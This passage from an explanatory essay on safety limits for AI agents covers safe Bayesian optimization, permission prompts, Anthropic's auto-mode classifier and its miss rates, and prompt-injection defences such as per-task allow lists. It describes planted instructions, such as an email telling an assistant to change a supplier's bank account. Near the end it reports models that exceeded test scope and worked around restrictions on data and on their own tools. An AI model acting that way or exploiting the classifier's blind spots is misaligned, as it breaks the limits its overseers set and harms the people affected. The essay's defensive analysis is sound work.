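Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, avoid this by assuming that the agent makes the worst permitted choice every time. Let $A(s)$ be the actions the shield permits in state $s$, and $H_k(s)$ the highest chance of harm within $k$ steps. This chance is 1 in a harmful state and 0 after a safe stop. In any other state, it is

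$$H_k(s)=\max_{a\in A(s)}\ \mathbb{E}\big[H_{k-1}(s')\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the states that action $a$ could lead to, weighted by their probabilities. In the example above, $H_4$ is 22%, so the shield would have to forbid something. If the state records whether the agent has already taken the risky action, the shield can allow it once.

They estimate the probabilities from logs of past runs and assume the worst values consistent with those logs. The resulting bound on risk holds for every agent that obeys the shield, so a company can replace its language model without repeating the calculation. In their tests, seven controllers produced no unsafe outcome in 1,050 runs.

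This guarantee depends on several assumptions. Engineers have to describe the state with a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the agent can write files", and those facts must capture everything in the history that affects what happens next. Engineers also need to know every possible result of each action, though not how likely each result is. The environment must respond the same way whichever agent acts. The agent must always be able to stop safely by handing control to a person.

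Refusing to act isn't always safe. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) give the example of a self-driving car approaching an obstacle at high speed, which may crash if its AI refuses to steer. They therefore train a fallback policy along with the guard, so that the guard can replace a dangerous action with a safer one.

They define failure by its effect in the world. For a shopping assistant, it might be a bank balance below the user's monthly living costs. If $\ell(s)$ measures how far state $s$ is from failure, with negative values meaning that failure has occurred, the guard tries to learn

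$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\,\min_{t\ge 0}\,\ell(s_t)$$

This is the closest the system comes to failure when it starts from $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$ that best avoids failure. States where $V$ is at least 0 form the largest invariant set. In simulated driving and shopping, the trained guards kept agents away from crashes and bankruptcy while preserving their performance. But training only approximates $V$, so the result does not prove safety, and a dangerous state can be classified as safe.

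Other guards for AI agents also rely on learned models to work out what state the agent is in. *SafeMCP* (2026) predicts the state a tool call will lead to, then withdraws tools that could cause irreversible harm from that state. *MENTOR* (2026) uses fixed rules to decide which calls are safe, but a language model first turns each tool's written reply into an event the rules can use. If that model labels a completed payment as failed, the rules may allow the agent to pay again.

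## Starting strict and loosening on evidence

Designers who start with strict limits, as the LessWrong series advises, can loosen them by turning a limit into a penalty or by keeping it absolute and admitting more candidates. The second way is safer if they have good evidence about the candidates they add. Some engineering algorithms collect this evidence step by step and make it unusually clear what the evidence has to include.

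### What a penalty lets through

Suppose a harmful candidate scores 12 points more than the best harmless one. A penalty of 10 points would leave it 2 points ahead, so the optimizer would choose it. A hard limit would exclude it regardless of its score.

A penalty of 13 would be enough here, but the designers can't know that without knowing the most that any harmful candidate could gain. If the domain grows and a new harmful candidate gains 20, that penalty will be too small. An enormous penalty would keep the optimizer from choosing the new candidate, but might also severely impair learning, as in the strategy game.

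Engineers face a related problem when they tune a controller, the software that decides how a machine moves. Some settings make the machine crash, and a simple remedy is to give every crash the same bad score. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, warn that choosing this score can take a lot of expert knowledge. The tuning software is usually designed for scores that change smoothly, and a badly chosen penalty makes them drop abruptly between the settings that work and those that crash.

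Penalties work well for drawbacks that people would accept in exchange for enough benefit, such as a higher electricity bill. They are a poor substitute for a limit that people want enforced regardless of the score.

### The price of a limit

For every limit that holds a search back, there is a rate at which the score would rise if the limit were loosened slightly. Suppose a delivery robot travelling at $v$ km/h earns a score of $20v - v^2$, which is highest at 10 km/h, and its designers limit it to 6 km/h. At the limit it scores 84. With a limit of 6.1 km/h it would score 84.79, so a small loosening adds about 8 points per km/h.

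Mathematicians call this price the Lagrange multiplier. If $V(b)$ is the best score possible under a limit $b$, the multiplier is

$$\lambda = \frac{dV}{db}$$

The designers could replace the limit with a penalty that subtracts 8 points per km/h. The robot's score would then be $20v - v^2 - 8v$, which is highest at 6 km/h, so the penalty and the limit would have the same effect. If fast deliveries become more valuable and the score before the penalty changes to $30v - v^2$, the robot speeds up to 11 km/h under the same penalty but stays at 6 km/h under the limit. Raising the limit slightly would then add 18 points per km/h, up from 8.

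The price is calculated only from the score, so it shows how much a small loosening would raise the score but not whether loosening is safe. The price would still be 8 even if the robot could no longer stop for a child at 6.1 km/h.

Designers can also measure how much the best score would rise if they added an option to an allow list. The best option on the household robot's list was running the boiler on high, which scored 70. Adding the curtains would raise the best score by 5, and adding the gas oven would raise it by 20. Designers who added the options with the largest gains first would start with the gas oven, which can produce carbon monoxide.

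Prices are still useful for deciding which limits to study first, since there is little reason to investigate a limit that has a price of zero. A high price also warns designers that the optimizer will go right up to that limit, so it matters a great deal if they have put it in the wrong place.

### How SafeOpt enlarges a safe set

In some problems, trying a candidate can do harm. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries. Therapists want the electrode setting that helps most, but they don't know in advance how a patient will respond, and bad settings can be painful. The paper's algorithm for such problems, SafeOpt, looks for the best setting while trying only settings it can show are safe.

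SafeOpt is a form of Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next test. The model is a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted value $\mu(x)$ for each setting $x$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for the uncertainty in that prediction. In the original version, a single unknown function $f$ is both the score and the measure of safety, and a setting is safe if $f(x)$ is at least a threshold $h$. Later versions allow separate safety measures.

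1. The designers supply an initial safe set, which can be a single setting that they know is safe.
2. SafeOpt computes a lower bound $\ell(x) = \mu(x) - \beta\sigma(x)$ and an upper bound $u(x) = \mu(x) + \beta\sigma(x)$ on each setting's true value. A larger $\beta$ makes the bounds more cautious.
3. It enlarges the safe set, using the assumption that $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. A new setting $x'$ joins if some setting $x$ already in the set satisfies $\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$, where $d$ is the distance between them.
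4. It finds the *potential maximizers*, the safe settings that could still turn out to be the best. These are the ones whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the set.
5. It finds the *potential expanders*, the safe settings that would let it certify new ones if their true values were as high as their upper bounds.
6. Among all the maximizers and expanders, it tests the setting with the widest gap between its bounds. It then updates the model and goes back to step 2.

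When even the widest gap is small enough, the search can stop and return the safe setting with the highest lower bound.

Suppose there is one dial, its settings start at 1, the safety threshold is 1, and safety changes by at most 2 per unit. A perfectly accurate measurement gives 5 at $x = 2$. That is 4 above the threshold, and safety needs at least two units of distance to fall that far, so everything up to $x = 4$ is safe. The bounds might now look like this:

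| Setting | Lower and upper bound | Could be the best? | Could enlarge the set? | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 to 6.5 | Yes | No | 3.0 |
| 2 | 5 to 5 | Yes | No | 0 |
| 3 | 3.2 to 4.8 | No | Yes, up to 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 to 4.5 | No | Yes, up to 5.75 | 3.3 |

SafeOpt tests setting 4 because it has the widest gap. The result is 3, which is 2 above the threshold, so the safe set extends one more unit, to 5.

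If the true safety is $7 - x$, it falls to the threshold at $x = 6$. Testing at 5 gives 2 and extends the set to 5.5, and testing there extends it to 5.75. Each test at the edge halves the remaining distance, so after ten tests the set ends about 0.001 short of the true boundary. It never crosses the boundary, because safety can't fall faster than the calculation assumes. With noisy measurements, the set has to stop growing earlier. For example, it would stop at 5.8 if the lower bounds always stayed 0.2 below the true values.

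An overcautious $L$ only slows the search. If the designers had assumed safety could change by 4 per unit, each test would have covered a quarter of the remaining distance, leaving the set about 0.23 short after ten tests.

An $L$ that is too low is dangerous. Suppose that safety actually falls by 4 per unit beyond $x = 2$. The true boundary is then at 3, and the value at 4 is −3. SafeOpt would still certify setting 4 and test it, so the designers might not discover their mistake until the test causes harm.

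SafeOpt can also miss the best setting. Suppose safety rises above the threshold again at $x = 8$ and reaches 9 at $x = 12$, higher than anywhere below 6. Everything in a stretch that SafeOpt certifies around a tested setting is safe, so no such stretch can cross the unsafe gap between 6 and 8. Sui and colleagues point out that no other algorithm with the same information could certify the far region either. Their theorem therefore guarantees that, with high probability, SafeOpt tests only safe settings and, after enough tests, finds one almost as good as the best it can safely reach.

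Testing expanders helps SafeOpt find better settings. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tests the certified setting with the highest upper bound. On 100 random functions, the simpler rule found worse settings on average, because it sometimes skipped low-scoring settings at the edge that would have led to better ones.

They also tried SafeOpt on recorded data, including film ratings and 351 stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries. In both cases, an ordinary optimizer soon chose something below the threshold. Its fourth recommendation for one viewer who loved *Return of the Jedi* was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which fell below it. SafeOpt explored much of what it could safely reach and very rarely chose something unsafe.

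### The gap between the proof and the software

The theorem holds only if $\beta$ is large enough for the bounds to contain the true function everywhere, at every step. Sui and colleagues give a formula for $\beta$, but its constants are huge. If the allowed chance of failure is 1% and the formula's model-complexity term is 1, the bounds for the first test extend about 170 standard deviations either side of the prediction, which is normally too wide to certify anything new.

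Programmers therefore used a convenient number instead, usually 2, 3 or 4. When Fiedler, Menn and colleagues wrote *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), they knew of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used the value the theory requires. They first tested bounds of two standard deviations on 100 artificial functions. The true function went outside the bounds somewhere in about 27% of data sets.

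A newer formula gives values of $\beta$ small enough to use, but it needs an upper limit on the function's *norm*, a number that grows as the function becomes larger or more irregular. Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function, with 20 tests per run. The last column shows how far the final choice had risen from the safety threshold toward the best possible value:

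| Version | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe test | Same, on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta$ fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, true norm of 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

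An engineer with a real machine has only one function and can't tell whether it is average or the worst, so the 28.6% is more worrying than the 4.0%.

When given the true norm, SafeOpt was safe but often couldn't start. Doubling the norm as a precaution made this problem much worse. Fiedler and colleagues also know of no way to work out a function's norm from what engineers typically know about a machine. Trial and error won't help, because it risks the unsafe trials that the method is supposed to prevent.

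Their own algorithm, LoSBO, certifies settings without using the Gaussian process at all. It needs $L$ and a limit $E$ on how wrong a measurement can be. After measuring $y$ at $x$, it certifies every setting $x'$ for which

$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$$

The proof takes one line. The true value at $x$ is at least $y - E$, and it can fall by at most $L$ per unit of distance from $x$. The Gaussian process still chooses which certified setting to test next, but it can't add settings to the safe set. I think this separation is the best idea in the paper, because engineers can tune the search however they like without weakening the limits on it.

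LoSBO's proof guarantees that no test will be unsafe if $L$ and $E$ are correct, so its zeros in the experiments are unsurprising. Fiedler and colleagues computed $L$ from the true functions and added 10%, which nobody can do with an unknown function. Encouragingly, the experiments also showed that LoSBO performed no worse for having this guarantee, although there is no proof that it will always explore everything it can reach.

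Real users have to get $L$ from somewhere else. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest physical knowledge or a highly accurate simulation. Estimating $L$ from the tests would be circular, since $L$ is needed to keep those tests safe. But engineers can at least argue about $L$, because a bound such as "this can't change by more than 2 degrees per notch" describes the machine. Few of them could say whether 10 is a sensible norm.

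SafeOpt and LoSBO also check every point on a grid, which becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. With 50 values per parameter, two parameters give 2,500 points and five give more than 300 million. Fiedler and colleagues therefore offer a variant that keeps LoSBO's safety rule but searches without a grid.

### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods each relax a different assumption, and most replace it with another. Most proofs for SafeOpt-style algorithms assume that large measurement errors are very rare and that errors are equally large at every setting. Radar sensors and network delays can break the first assumption. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) simulates many errors from a model of the noise and uses the largest as the limit. For one measurement, 459 simulated errors are enough to be 99%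 confident that the real error has at most a 1% chance of exceeding that limit. The paper proves the algorithm safe and tests it on artificial examples and a simulated robot arm. But the algorithm still requires the function's norm, which is the most awkward assumption.

In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) compute bounds without using the norm. They generate many random functions that fit the measurements so far, then use the highest and lowest values among them at each setting as the bounds. These bounds can account for sudden jumps if the random functions include them. They used the method to tune the controller of a real Furuta pendulum, which hangs from a motor-driven rotating arm. After 20 rounds, the controller performed much better than at the start, and no test had broken a safety limit. The guarantee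 assumes that the true function comes from the same distribution as the random ones, so the bounds can be wrong if the real machine has a jump and the random functions don't.

Designers can reach a separate safe region if they have evidence from elsewhere. In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Castell Blasco and Bouton, 2026), two researchers at the telecoms company Ericsson tune mobile phone antennas in simulation. Testing one setting on a real network can take up to a day, and a bad setting can leave people without a signal. Before tuning an antenna's tilt, their algorithm finds another antenna that responded similarly to changes in beam width. It then adds ten data points from that antenna to its model. In one run, the borrowed data made three separate safe regions reachable.

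This made the early search more efficient than with a standard version of SafeOpt. But the borrowed points also go into the model used to predict which settings are safe, so data from an antenna that only looks similar could lead the algorithm to label a setting safe when it would cut people off.

A robot also has to travel safely to the place it wants to test. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for robots that may skid on the way, such as a rover on sand or ice. A place has to pass three checks. It must be safe itself, the robot must be able to return from it to the starting area without leaving safe ground, and the robot must be able to get there without risking a slide into danger. The second check serves the same purpose as the invariant sets used in shields. Shinde and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a real robot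 arm handling unfamiliar objects. The robot doesn't know in advance which places are dangerous, but the method assumes that it knows the probabilities of skidding.

Some researchers don't require zero violations. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026) consider a drug trial in which a new treatment mustn't be much worse than the standard one. Nobody can observe how a patient on the new drug would have done on the standard one, so the method estimates an upper bound on that result. Suppose the new drug lowers a patient's blood pressure by 12 points, the standard drug would have lowered it by at most 14, and doctors accept a shortfall of 3. The new drug passes because the shortfall is at most 2.

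The doctors also choose how often the treatment may fail this test. At 1%, up to 10 patients in 1,000 could do worse than the limit allows. The method becomes more cautious when the failure rate gets too high, so it learns partly from failures. It kept to the chosen rate in tests with a chemical reaction simulator and with film ratings. Allowing some failures is reasonable when each one means a slightly worse result for one patient, but the method is unsuitable when a single failure would be catastrophic.

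### What engineers do with real machines

Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies, published up to 2025, that used Bayesian optimization to tune controllers on real hardware. More than half (57) used the basic method, with no special treatment of safety or anything else. Other methods add limits. *Constrained* optimization requires only the final setting to respect the limits, so tests along the way can break them, whereas *safe* optimization requires every test to respect them. An intermediate version allows a limited number of failures.

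The choice depends on how much damage a failed test would do. If a robot can fall over harmlessly, a few falls are acceptable while looking for a better way to walk, and SafeOpt would be needlessly slow. SafeOpt makes sense if a fall would destroy the robot.

Engineers have used SafeOpt and its variants on quadrotors, motor drives, pendulums and legged robots, and one team tuned a car's steering with LoSBO. Most practical applications still set $\beta$ to a fixed number such as 2 or 3. Stenger and colleagues accept that this often invalidates the guarantee, but say it can still produce usefully cautious behaviour. At least one team, working on self-driving racing cars, reported safety violations caused by wrongly set model parameters. The vast majority of the 110 studies tuned fewer than ten parameters, so they provide little evidence about domains as large as the ones AI agents search.

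Many of these successes are stronger evidence for cautious step-by-step testing in general than for SafeOpt's theorem, since most of the teams didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

### What a good track record leaves out

A record of safe results may not justify loosening a limit, though people who loosen limits by judgement often rely on one. In the one-dial example, suppose the test at setting 4 had shown only that the setting was safe. The designers would know that the value there was at least 1, but it could be exactly 1, so they couldn't certify anything beyond 4, even after a thousand more safe results at that setting. The measurement of 3 justified another unit because it showed how much margin was left.

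Loosening by SafeOpt's method therefore requires designers to set a safety threshold beforehand and measure how close each test came to it. They also need a limit on how quickly safety can change between settings, so that they can use the settings they have tested to judge which untested ones are safe. The steps get smaller as the results approach the threshold. People relying on their own judgement can easily take larger steps instead, because each success makes them more confident. Users who widen an AI agent's permissions after a run of good results usually have no measure of how close those results came to being unsafe.

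Bounding the rate of change is the hardest requirement to meet outside engineering. Turning a dial from 4 to 5 is clearly a small step, but computer commands have no such scale. Changing one character can turn "delete the temporary files in this folder" into a command to delete something else. If a tiny step can have an effect of any size, no finite $L$ is valid, and a safe result shows only that the tested command is safe. Designers then have to judge new commands individually or prove something about a whole group of them. They can also test commands on an isolated copy of the system, where a failure does little damage, but they then need a reason to believe that the real system will respond the same way.

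Evidence also goes out of date. SafeOpt's certified set only grows, which is a mistake if the machine changes as it wears out. Stenger and colleagues describe a method for a quadcopter whose behaviour changes over time. It combines ideas from safe optimization with updates when it detects a change. Designers who loosen limits by hand can do something similar by recording which tests justified each permission. When the system changes, they can withdraw the permission until someone repeats those tests.

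## What happens to lists in everyday use by AI agents

When someone loosens a limit on an AI agent, it is often a user who wants to finish a job and is tired of being interrupted. The best evidence of what happens next comes from coding agents, language models that read and edit files and run commands on a user's computer, sometimes for hours at a time.

### Allow, block or ask

Coding agents usually have both an allow list and a block list, and they ask the user about everything else. If the user reads the questions, this is as strict as an allow list, because an unlisted action doesn't run until the user approves it. If the user approves everything, only the block list restricts the agent, and most block lists of commands are incomplete.

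Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked the user by default before every file write and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users could write allow rules to let it run particular commands without asking. They could also turn off all the questions, which Anthropic advised doing only in an isolated environment.

Many projects seem to set no limits of their own. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files from public code repositories. Fewer than 1% declared any permission limits, compared with 33% of files that configure GitHub's automated workflows. Madatha calls this result only indicative, because the software that looked for limits was fragile and found only 31 real cases.

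### How users wear the limits down

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve those too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, so they do say no when a question seems worth reading.

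Many users have also permanently turned off some of the permission questions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow rule for commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command. Another 43% allow any command that starts a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive, because a Python program can delete files, send data or run other commands. If both percentages refer to all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule allowed nearly anything.

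A rule like this probably looks modest to the person who writes it. The agent keeps asking to run Python, the user has been happy with every Python program so far, and adding one line to the allow list stops the interruptions.

The last step is to switch the prompts off, and 25% of interactive sessions now start that way. Some of those sessions may run on isolated machines where little can go wrong, but Anthropic doesn't report how many.

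Users of other agents have the same problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks. The reviewers found that users routinely had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions.

### Testing whether people read the prompts

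To find out whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

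The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. A classifier, a language model that judges each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
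| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both, the two together would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the natural explanation, but part of the drop may be because people who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach 50.

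The code wasn't the testers' own and a mistake couldn't hurt their company, so a developer working on a live customer database would probably read more carefully. The article doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the study, and Anthropic was defending a change to its own product. Even so, developers would have to be much more careful than the testers to close the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

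Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, and a model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

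### A classifier for unlisted actions

Anthropic's answer was "auto mode", in which the classifier replaces the user as the judge of unlisted actions. It became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design, which mixes both kinds of list:

| Part of the design | What happens | Kind of list |
|---|---|---|
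| Built-in tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files | They run without a check | Allow list |
| Edits to files inside the project folder | They run without a check | Allow list, defined by a rule |
| Users' narrow allow rules, such as running a code formatter | They still apply | Allow list |
| Users' broad allow rules, such as running any Python program | Auto mode sets them aside | None, so the classifier judges these actions |
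| Everything else | The classifier looks for more than twenty kinds of harm | Mostly a block list |
| A few absolute bans, such as sending code or secrets to an outside party | The classifier should refuse even if the user asks | Block list meant as a hard limit |

Auto mode sets aside the broad rules, which would otherwise let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. Users' settings files don't change, and the rules apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic admits that its list of over-broad rules will inevitably be incomplete.

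The classifier has a small allow list of trusted places as well as its block rules. By default, this list contains only the repository the user is working in, and the classifier treats sending data anywhere not on the list as a possible leak. It also treats actions the agent decides on by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete branches from a shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. But an action that matches none of the block rules normally goes ahead.

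The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving an action. It also doesn't see the web pages and files the agent reads, because an attacker could hide instructions in them.

It works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. The second reasons at more length about whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

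| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real oversteps missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it more than doubles the misses. Anthropic accepted this because a tool that blocks one ordinary action in twelve would be tiresome to use. With the second stage, the false alarm rate is 0.4%, or about one in 250 actions.

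The 17% miss rate is a better guide to everyday risk than the 11% from the tester study, because the study's commands were plainly dangerous, while a real overstep often follows a request that seems to cover it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, however, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

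A blocked agent can also try something else, and Anthropic encourages it to look for a safer route. This is usually helpful, but it gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake. If an agent made three harmful attempts and each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would get through about 43% of the time. Auto mode goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, which limits repeated attempts but doesn't prevent them.

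Even the absolute bans, which no user request is supposed to outweigh, can fail, because the classifier can only block a leak it recognises.

### How the classifier does against attackers

Deliberate attacks are a harder test than an agent's own mistakes. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue that if a guard is right 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%. Nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy, and attackers can search for inputs that it misclassifies as harmless. Madatha likewise argues that one unpredictable component can't be a trustworthy control on another, and wants the controls written in ordinary code that people can test.

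Anthropic commissioned two tests of this. The safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen the classifier, whose miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks Apollo had kept secret, so it hadn't simply learned the examples it was shown.

In the other test, the company Trajectory Labs planted malicious instructions in material that the agents read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models without auto mode, so most of the resistance came from the models rather than from auto mode. The attacks had also been tuned against an older model.

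### A separate allow list for each task

An agent doesn't need to be able to send money to summarise an email. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a website where programmers track their work. On that site, the agent needs only to open the issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything. No fixed list suits both requests, so the researchers suggest working out the permissions from each task.

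An agent with more access than it needs can do a lot of damage if someone hijacks it. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected four language models to 122 real tools for managing systems such as cloud servers, databases and email. They planted malicious instructions in what the models read. With no added defences, the attacks succeeded 84.8% of the time on average.

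In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) measured how much a separate list for each task helps. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what other programs can access. Researchers have proved mathematically that certain configurations of it enforce their access rules. Alhindi gave every tool function its own channel through the kernel, so an agent without the channel for a function can't call it, whatever its language model outputs.

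The experiment used the banking and Slack sections of AgentDojo, a standard test in which an agent does office tasks while an attacker's instructions sit in the data it reads. There were 37 tasks without an attack and 249 cases with one, and Alhindi ran each three times:

| | Agent can call every function | Agent can call only the task's functions |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed | 48% | 7% |
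| Tasks completed without an attack | 68% | 58% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |

The drop in attacks is large and consistent. The drop in completed tasks isn't statistically significant, but 37 tasks are too few to rule out a real loss, and ten percentage points would matter to a user. Part of that loss may be avoidable, because the model still saw a description of every function and sometimes failed a task by trying to use one it couldn't call.

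Alhindi also replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker wanted. With all the functions available, the script succeeded in 248 of the 249 cases. The task lists stopped 73% of those attacks, and this result doesn't depend on the model's ability to resist them.

Every attack that still succeeded used functions the task needed. About half paid the attacker through the payment function, which the agent needed to pay a bill. The list permitted payments but didn't specify who could receive them.

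These lists were close to ideal because Alhindi took them from the benchmark's own solutions, but nobody has the solution to a new task in advance. A language model can write the list instead. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports results for a filter in which a model reads the task description and picks the relevant tools before the agent starts work. With this filter, attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time, and the agent completed 69.7% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 67.1% with no defence. A classifier that looked for planted instructions allowed a similar 7.9% of attacks, but the agent then completed only 42.1% of its tasks.

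More detailed rules can deal with the payment problem. *NOMOS* (2026) describes software that turns a written policy into checks on each tool call and its details, such as the recipient. On the banking and Slack tests, between 44% and 71% of attacks succeeded without the checks, depending on the model and the test. With the checks, no harmful action ran in any attack that the benchmark counted as successful. However, the benchmark's count left out some harm. Attackers could still divert payments to payees already on the known list, and in nine cases on another test the agent carried out deletions that an attacker had ordered.

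An allow list can also limit what an agent reads. Alhindi built a team of agents to pay a company's suppliers, then sent the team an email telling any AI assistant to change a supplier's bank account. The agents changed the account in 7 of 40 runs. Alhindi then replaced the agent that read the email with an ordinary program that passes on only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 more runs, no account changed. This approach wouldn't suit a team that has to understand the full text of its messages, such as one that answers complaints.

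None of this prevents individually permitted actions from adding up to harm. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists limits on combined actions among the main unresolved gaps in the field.

Developers can also train agents to use less of the access they have. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) used such training to reduce cases of excess authority by about 7 percentage points. They recommend it as a supplement to permission checks and isolation.

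### Taking internet access away again

Limits on AI agents can also get tighter. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a report on a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute no longer provides internet access as standard in these tests.

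Anthropic first tried a looser remedy, a block list, in its own tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting online. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It still allows any internet access that the testers intended the model to have.

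On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further cases. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and had worked around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

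The suspension of internet access returns the evaluations to a much smaller domain. A model with no connection can't submit a form on a government website, so nobody has to predict which forms would cause trouble. But the tests become less realistic, since many of the jobs people give to agents involve the internet.

Later that month, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps. So the company was removing prompts for its customers while tightening the limits on its own tests. These decisions conflict less than they seem to, because customers can switch off a limit that annoys them, so Anthropic has to offer one they will tolerate. In its own evaluations, Anthropic decides whether there is a connection at all, and it can accept the inconvenience of tighter limits.

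### Do strict lists defeat themselves?

The argument against strict limits is that users may turn them off and lose their protection. Suppose 25% of sessions run without prompts and dangerous commands are equally common in every session. If users reviewed every command perfectly in the remaining sessions, the prompts would stop 75% of the dangerous ones. If they reviewed only as well as the paid testers, the prompts would stop about 10%. A classifier that misses 17% of dangerous commands would stop 83%, provided everybody left it on.

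This argument holds only if people who had switched the prompts off move to the classifier and keep using it. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers toward skipping the checks entirely. About 10% of its sessions now include a refusal. This is encouraging, but it is one customer's experience, reported in Anthropic's own announcement. A fall in the share of all sessions that start with no checks would be better evidence.

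Anthropic concedes that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for somebody who actually reads every command, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

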